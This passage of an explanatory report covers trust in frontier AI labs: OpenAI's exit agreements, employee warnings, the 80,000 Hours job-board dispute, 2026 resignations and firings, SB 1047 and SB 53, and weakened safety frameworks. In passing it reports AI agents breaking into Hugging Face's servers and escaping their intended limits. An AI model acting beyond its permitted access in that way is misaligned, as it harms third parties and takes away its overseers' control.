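*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's description of the days after the resignations. Outsiders could only speculate about whether the researchers had been pushed out or were protesting some dangerous project, because no former employee was talking. Before anyone knew about the contracts, an outsider could reasonably have found such silence reassuring, since people who leave a dangerous company would be expected to say so.

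Some invented numbers illustrate how the exit contracts made a departing employee's silence less reassuring. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be sound or unsound. When people are free to speak, 90% of those who leave a sound lab stay silent because they have little to complain about, but only 30% of those who leave an unsound lab do, because most raise the alarm. A person who leaves silently is then three times as likely to have come from a sound lab, so the outsider should raise the chance that the lab is sound from 50% to 75%. If a contract instead keeps 99% of people quiet at a sound lab and 97% at an unsound one, the same silence should raise that chance only to about 50.5%.

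| Invented example | Silent at a sound lab | Silent at an unsound lab | Odds in favour of a sound lab | Chance that the lab is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers free to speak | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Leavers bound by contract | 99% | 97% | 1.02 to 1 | 50.5% |

With the contract in force, an outsider can learn almost nothing from silence. An outsider who does not know about the contract is misled further as more people leave and say nothing. If five people leave freely, decide independently and all stay silent, the odds are 243 to 1 in favour of a sound lab. Under the contract, the same five silences give odds of about 1.1 to 1. Colleagues talk to one another, so their decisions are not independent and 243 to 1 is too high, but an outsider who did not know about the contracts could still have become very confident without good reason.

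Much of the damage came from the secrecy clause, which barred departing employees from mentioning OpenAI's ban on criticism. Outsiders therefore went on treating former employees' silence as freely chosen. If the ban had been public, outsiders would have known to ignore the silence.

After discovering the contracts, the outsider in the example should return to about 50%, and no lower, because silence under such contracts is evidence of neither safety nor danger. Any further loss of trust needs another reason, such as the view that a well-run lab would be less likely to use these contracts. The example covers only people who left OpenAI, and how far it applies to another lab depends on what that lab asked its own leavers to sign.

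### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help them, because those mostly cover illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. They asked the labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent body, and to encourage open criticism. They also asked the labs not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

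Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. He offered little evidence for this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

This may be because the signatories knew of no dramatic misconduct and were objecting to the company's general direction, which would fit Kokotajlo's account of losing trust gradually. Or they may have known more than they could say, since their agreements with OpenAI still restricted them, as Platformer pointed out. A company can release an employee from a ban on criticism and still hold them to confidentiality. Outsiders therefore faced a smaller version of the problem the letter described, because they could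 not tell whether the signatories had nothing more to report or were not allowed to report it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's job adverts

The revelations soon affected career advice. 80,000 Hours, an organisation close to effective altruism, advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a widely used job board. In July, Raemon (2024) published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He cited the broken compute promise, the exit agreements, Helen Toner's account of how Altman had treated the board, and several former employees' doubts about OpenAI's safety culture, some of which he had heard privately.

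Raemon thought a few people could still do useful work at OpenAI if they had a clear plan, held on to their own judgement under pressure, and could tell research on catastrophic risk from research that mainly improved products. But a job board reaches many people who don't meet those conditions. He wrote that two groups of alignment researchers had now left the company. He guessed that exit agreements had bound most of the first group, so its lack of criticism meant little. Several people in the second group had said openly that they no longer trusted OpenAI. He concluded that OpenAI had lost the benefit of the doubt and should now have to show why good people ought to join.

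For OpenAI to regain its standing, he wanted it to take steps that a company that was only pretending would find difficult. His clearest example was Altman's departure, which he did not expect. Another announcement like the Superalignment team would not persuade him, because the company could do the minimum needed to look good. Until OpenAI took such steps, he wanted to keep some diplomatic relations with it but give it no free help. He would also have liked to see Anthropic's jobs removed, but he was less sure about this and thought a warning next to its adverts might be enough.

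Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed with much of this. He wrote that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and that he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. After the news in May, his team had cut its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work, a small share of what the company advertised. But he would not remove those. He argued that the board existed to point people to useful jobs, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

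He argued that a security engineer does good whatever the managers' motives are, because even a reckless company would not want competitors to get its models, and the world is better off if the models do not leak. He also thought it was worth having talented people do safety research at the company, even if they lacked political power there and came second to the people making the models more capable. He conceded that this weakness could make such jobs worse than similar ones elsewhere.

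Raemon replied that a company could call any job a safety job, and he asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI did. His example was a current advert for the Alignment Science team, which listed duties such as writing code to train models and running machine learning experiments. He gave a 60% chance that the job was mainly about making models more capable. He worried about safetywashing, the practice of presenting ordinary or inadequate work as safety work to gain trust, and thought it could also give people who took such jobs a distorted idea of safety research.

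Barnes said he did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies. He had already left out some jobs because he doubted they were about safety, and he would stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to something less focused on safety. Raemon found this too trusting, because OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team had also been a written statement about its safety work, and he regarded that promise as close to a plain lie.

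Anyone can apply Barnes's test, but it is slow and fairly easy to pass. A team could regularly publish papers on making current products behave better without getting any closer to controlling superintelligence. Some researchers think that work on current models is the best preparation for later ones, so even an expert might not be able to tell whether such a team had passed.

Another commenter questioned what the adverts achieved, since OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world and anyone capable of important safety work there would already know it was hiring. The commenter thought the adverts would mainly influence undecided people, through 80,000 Hours' reputation. This objection holds even if every listed job is worth doing, so it is harder to answer than the one about fake safety roles. Barnes accepted that an implied endorsement could be a problem, and his team rewrote the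 warnings on its OpenAI adverts.

Raemon and Barnes agreed about OpenAI, which is more informative than the difference in points between Raemon's post (266) and Barnes's first reply (97). In July 2024 Barnes, the manager of a leading career service, said publicly that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but he kept sending people to work for them in selected roles.

### Speaking out without leaving

By September 2025 some writers were asking worried employees to speak out instead of resigning. A LessWrong essay urged people at the labs who feared an existential catastrophe to say so openly, and to add that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems until someone knew how to do it safely. Employees from several labs replied in the comments and disagreed with one another.

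One commenter who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global halt lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He still thought his job was probably good on balance, because he wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence. He would probably have quit if he had believed that many people at rival labs felt as he did and would act on it. Katja Grace's game about the race rests on the same reasoning.

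A Google DeepMind safety researcher rejected the essay's advice. He did not think a ban was politically possible, and he doubted that more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would ever call for one. He thought public statements would reduce his influence with colleagues and change little, since famous scientists had already said the same things. He preferred to argue inside the company, for example with a memo that many colleagues might read. He also said that an employee who made inflammatory remarks in an interview would probably not be fired, but might stop getting permission to give interviews.

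That limit troubled one critic, who argued that politicians look to the labs for signs of danger, and that cheerful interviews about technical progress mislead them if the speaker privately thinks the whole enterprise should stop. He thought even twelve respected people in one lab could make their colleagues feel able to say more. If a lab would not let its researchers mention their real opinion in passing, he thought they should leave and give that as the reason.

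The DeepMind researcher thought that large companies normally manage what staff say to the press, so learning this should not change anyone's view of a job. He has a point, because a rule about interviews is far milder than a lifelong ban backed by the threat of losing millions. But both have the same kind of effect on outsiders, who cannot easily tell how much lab employees are leaving out.

### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

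On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the labs' safety work real but too weak for the competitive pressure around it. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence. He said his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

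The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed in his job, and his reply is a counterexample to the idea that labs always keep their safety staff quiet, since few outside critics have said anything more alarming about Anthropic.

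Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he would join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. He thought competition pushed every lab, not only Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. He believed that just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a success, but that labs which agreed on restraint might break competition law. He also thought that politicians would not act while only the companies could see what was happening, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He therefore wanted companies to report more about their progress and accidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety policies.

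Three weeks after Benton's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

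Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

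OpenAI has not said what information they shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule because he thought an evaluator needed to see the material. The researchers' other claim does not depend on who is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week before. If so, outsiders should again read less into the silence of OpenAI's safety staff, this time including current employees.

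On the day of the letter, Yoshua Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the researchers he had trained. He wrote that safety work in the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He offered his own past as a warning, saying that for years he had played down his colleagues' arguments about danger because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm.

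Bengio rejected the claim that each lab had to win because its rivals would be worse, and said that no company and neither of the two leading countries was ready to build AI safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. He suggested working elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was therefore recruiting as well as giving advice, though he had moved his own research to AI safety years before this appeal.

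### The case for staying

Bengio accepted that there were real reasons to stay. Lab employees have far more information and resources than the public, and some research requires them, such as experiments on a model that only its developer has. The DeepMind researcher who argued against public statements said that he had reduced risk there through his research and through specific changes he had helped to bring about. He added that labs, teams and jobs differ too much for one rule to cover them all. A researcher whose project needs little compute, at a lab where managers listen, is in a very different position from the Superalignment team in early 2024.

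Many of Benton's former colleagues had a second argument for staying: they felt that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. This is most convincing for safety staff. If half of a safety team leaves, the lab may hire people who care less about the problem, or hire nobody, while work on stronger models goes on. It is less convincing for someone like Coxon, who helped to build those models, because losing a skilled pretraining researcher might slow the lab down a little. Though the argument can still be correct, it also gives employees a convenient reason to keep a well-paid and interesting job, which is the kind of self-deception Bengio confessed to.

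Even a worried employee with no power may do some good. In an EA Forum discussion of jobs that might be largely ceremonial, one commenter said that researchers who build powerful models may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who fears it. Such a person can also put warnings in writing and will already be there if the company's politics change. Paul Christiano made a similar bet at a much higher level when he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

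People who favour outside pressure need insiders too. Kahn learned about the missing compute from people who knew the Superalignment team's work, and Vox learned about the exit agreements from former employees who leaked the papers. If everyone who cared about safety had refused to work at OpenAI in 2020, the public might have heard of neither. But insiders can help in this way only if they are willing and able to talk, so the exit agreements hurt the case for working inside a lab more than the compute shortage alone could have. They made it hard for outsiders to find out that the shortage had made some jobs less useful.

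People who leave the labs still depend on those inside. At METR, Benton will be trying to find out what the labs are doing, but an outside evaluator can learn only what a company and its staff are prepared to share. Korbak had been one of the people at OpenAI whose job was to talk to METR.

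## How did the labs' positions on SB 1047 affect trust in them as partners on regulation?

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan against catastrophes and let auditors check their work. Lab leaders had been saying for more than a year that they wanted regulation, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill. Anthropic asked for large changes, got about half of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

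OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 gave its critics their clearest example of a company that favours regulation in general but opposes it when it is written into a specific bill. There is much less evidence that the episode changed anyone's strategy.

### What the bill would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, which left out most start-ups and university groups. Their developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have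 held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

A California Assembly committee proposed amending SB 1047 to require outside audits from 2028. The bill also included protections for employees and contractors who reported dangers. The public had learned of OpenAI's exit agreements a few months earlier.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) compared the plans SB 1047 required to the safety frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily, and noted that 16 companies had promised in May to publish their own. The labs therefore had little reason to object to having a plan, but they could still object to the state deciding whether it was good enough and to the penalties if it wasn't.

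### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic did not support the July version of the bill but promised to back it if the legislature made all the changes the company wanted. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The state could have sued a developer for large penalties if its tests did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew which tests would. Its own leaders had spent months writing its safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic also worried that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might lock the industry into poor methods.

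Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and the state would punish a developer only for having no plan, ignoring its plan, lying about it or creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's requests, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product.

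Deterrence works poorly for the largest risks. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful, and no one could sue after human extinction. The safety community was concerned mainly with extinction, so it had reason to see the power to act before harm occurred as among the most valuable parts of the bill.

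The legislature amended the bill in mid-August. Anthropic described the result as halfway between the original and its own version, and its two letters show where the compromise fell:

| | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Tests must give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Developer decides | Developer decides the details but must take "reasonable care" |
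| Enforcement before harm | Lawsuits for large penalties | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general can seek a court order under any part of the bill |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | No division, but another state agency takes some of its powers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | No change |
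| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors, on a wide range of subjects | Employees only, on false statements or breaches of the plan | No change |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Removed | No change |

The amended bill kept the audits, though a developer did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### Two letters on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about the amended bill on 21 August 2024. In a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that the federal government should set rules for frontier models. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would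 leave California.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety plans and the state bodies that would oversee them but objected to them as state measures, and did not say that any particular duty was unworkable.

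Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the company's August letter to Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He agreed that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because serious misuse might be only one to three years away. He thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was "not certain of this". He valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since at the time nothing stopped them from misleading the public. He still worried about the audits, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and whistleblower rules that people might abuse. The letter was useful to the bill's supporters, but Amodei never explicitly asked Newsom to sign the bill.

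Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the companies' common reason was a fear of hampering innovation. Meta had a particular problem because it let anyone download its models and could not recall them. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only models a developer directly controlled, which solved part of that problem, but the question of liability remained. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all four, cautiously supported the bill.

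### Had OpenAI changed its mind?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. Days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an international body for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. SB 1047 was less strict than these proposals, as it would have let developers release models without a licence or other permission from the state.

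OpenAI's preference for federal rules in 2024 was consistent with Altman's proposal, which he had made to Congress. But the federal measures Kwon cited were much weaker than a licence. As he described them, one bill would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would give researchers access to computing resources, and a third would train workers and teach students about AI. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or write a safety plan. He also pointed to voluntary commitments, which the company could drop without breaking any law.

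OpenAI could have answered this doubt by naming a binding federal bill it would support, or by saying which parts of SB 1047 Congress should copy. Kwon did neither, so his argument for federal regulation was in practice an argument for waiting. In October 2026, Congress was still debating what a frontier safety law should contain.

### The employees' letter and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly urged Newsom to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. This weakened the claim that only people who did not understand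 the technology wanted the bill. But the signatories were a small share of the companies' staff, and some had already left.

Newsom vetoed the bill three weeks later. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained the governor had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

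Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no role for California in addressing the technology's national security risks, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. He also faced pressure from outside the labs. The Chamber of Commerce and several of California's Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi had criticised the bill publicly. His published reasons do not show how much the labs' letters influenced him.

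### How people read the labs' positions

The harshest judgement came from two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team. In a public letter answering Kwon, they said they had already lost trust in the company, so its opposition to the bill disappointed but did not surprise them. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

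Others thought the bill itself was the problem. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had made it clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had warned earlier that companies might register elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Lofgren was not selling an AI model, so her objections show that a person could oppose SB 1047 without wanting to protect a lab. This view makes it easier to believe that OpenAI opposed the bill in good faith, but it does less to explain why the company offered so little as an alternative.

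Opinions of Anthropic depended on how people understood the purpose of its amendments. One could see them as an attempt to use the lab's reputation for safety to remove the state's power to act before harm occurred. But Wiener called the changes he had accepted "very reasonable". Nathan Calvin, then a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told TechCrunch that the changes would support the bill's goal of making AI safer while leaving room for innovation. The bill lost some of its force but gained qualified approval from a major developer. This was close to Scott Alexander's 2022 suggestion that good relations with the labs might help the safety community get workable rules.

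Amodei gave his own account in a post in December 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report that quotes the post at length, he had believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He said the other companies hated the bill far more than most legislation. He said he had therefore drafted several alternative structures for it himself, written most of the July letter, and telephoned Newsom to repeat the company's position. He was defending his record two years later, but his account fits the letters. If it is accurate, the bill failed even though the chief executive of a large AI company had worked hard on a compromise.

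None of these people said the dispute had turned them from cooperation to outside pressure. Kokotajlo and Saunders had left OpenAI months before. In their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action said they would continue working for AI safety laws. SB 1047 was itself outside pressure, and its sponsors had chosen it before they knew how OpenAI would respond. The letters probably confirmed existing distrust of OpenAI more than they created it.

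### SB 53 and the money against state laws

Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Anthropic, which had requested that deadline in 2024, endorsed the new bill before it passed, calling it "a solid path" to thoughtful governance. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August 2025 the company had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones.

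Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up safety and liability provisions to get it passed. SB 53 was therefore weaker than the compromise Anthropic had offered in July 2024. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of that offer. In its August 2024 letter, it had also warned that if a law only required openness, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval.

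*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also reduced the number of employees who could claim SB 53's whistleblower protection. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work may not qualify. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had wanted wider protection.

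The industry also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It opposes strict state laws on AI, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill in the state. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not formally OpenAI's position, but a safety advocate could still reasonably consider them when deciding whether to trust OpenAI as a partner on regulation.

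Amodei wrote that Anthropic had funded groups on the other side. He said that after SB 53 became law, the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in Illinois, which he believed now had the country's strongest law. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* (September 2026) independently supports part of this account. It described a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

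That month, Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their intended limits. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch". The order did not yet require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that experts would consider a shutdown requirement together with independent audits.

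### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

By October 2026 Anthropic had the best record on regulation of any large lab. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and many safety advocates were appalled. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He had defended the 2024 amendments and now worked for Encode, a group that OpenAI had since subpoenaed.

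*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Both required outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act set standards for the evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, predicted that these evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

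The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing an order.

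Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the draft went further and would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to restrict a frontier model than under existing law. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models escaping containment, and AI that carries out AI research.

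Parts of Anthropic's draft followed from its earlier position. In 2024 it had also wanted the state to wait until harm occurred before acting against a developer that published a safety plan, followed it and described it honestly, unless a catastrophe was imminent. Other parts were hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. Amodei had written in 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and in endorsing SB 53 the company had asked for regulators who could update the rules. Two years after Amodei wrote that, the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model.

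Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants, and that they may treat the text as a starting point. Cimino's explanation may be sincere, but Mowshowitz may still be right about the effect, since a legislator who wants a weak law can point out that the most safety-minded lab wrote one.

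In his December post, Amodei took responsibility and said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. He was answering Bullock, who had written that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. According to the Chinese translation of the post in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he promised to support measures including mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow down AI that builds better AI, and powers to delay a dangerous model. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which is close to the opposite of the leaked draft.

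Other readers asked why Amodei, the head of a private company, was drafting American laws at all. Their complaint applies to any strategy that relies on labs to help write the rules. The labs know the technology best, but legislators and advocates who depend on that knowledge may not notice when a company's proposal protects the company.

### Whether "the labs" is still a useful phrase

On regulation, "the labs" is now a more misleading label than a useful one, because OpenAI and Anthropic have taken opposing positions. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic thought the bill was probably worth having. The two companies disagreed again over regulation in Massachusetts two years later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed a campaign against strict state laws, and Anthropic has funded opposition to that campaign. An advocate who treated the two companies as one group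 would have missed a chance to win Anthropic's help with SB 53.

The companies do share an interest in limiting a government's power to stop their models, since each would be harmed if its model were stopped by mistake. Anthropic tried to limit that power in both 2024 and 2026, even while it supported other rules. It is therefore more accurate to describe each company's position on each bill, and to ask separately whether the company would let anyone stop it. Outside scrutiny also seems to matter for the friendliest lab. Anthropic promised to revise its draft only after a leak and several days of public criticism, often from people who had been its allies.

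## Did the labs weaken their safety commitments, and what followed for trust in promises?

While legislators argued over SB 1047, the frontier labs were already working under safety rules they had written themselves. In 2025 and early 2026, all three leading labs disappointed people who had relied on those rules. Google released its best model three weeks before publishing a safety report. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards and later dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

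Google came closest to breaking a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rewrote their promises before they had to keep them. Anthropic's decision about its commitment to pause probably damaged trust the most, because many people in the safety community had treated that commitment as the best example of a lab binding itself.

### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft. Under the strictest frameworks, the lab has to stop training or hold back the model if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September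 2023.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to have such frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before release and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in testing.

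Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". An earlier agreement had already given some reason to doubt such commitments. At the Bletchley Park summit in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly noted a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

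A safety promise can fail in three ways, though critics tend to call any later retreat a broken promise. A lab breaks a promise when it doesn't do what it clearly said it would do, which gives outsiders reason to doubt its word. If it instead rewrites the promise in time to avoid a breach, they learn that its word holds only until keeping it becomes difficult. And if the promise was too vague for anyone to tell whether the lab kept it, they should have relied on it less from the start.

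### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free. It described the model as its most capable yet but published nothing about safety tests. Google normally reports how it built and tested a model in a document called a model card. According to a timeline by PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental".

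Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken promises it made in Seoul and at a White House meeting in July 2023. At the White House, the companies had agreed to publish reports for all significant new models they released to the public. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing a model, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A later update mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

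In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which had also protested at Google DeepMind over the delay. The lawmakers called it "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Fortune (2025) reported, and asked Google for a timetable for future safety reports. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those who had tested its models. But Google also said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

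The companies had promised to publish reports, but neither set of commitments included a deadline, such as the day of release, so it is unclear whether Google broke its word on timing. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because the Seoul commitments called for companies to explain who was involved, and Google named its testers only after months of questions. One safety researcher who first doubted that Google had broken any commitment conceded, after looking at the details, that it had not fully complied.

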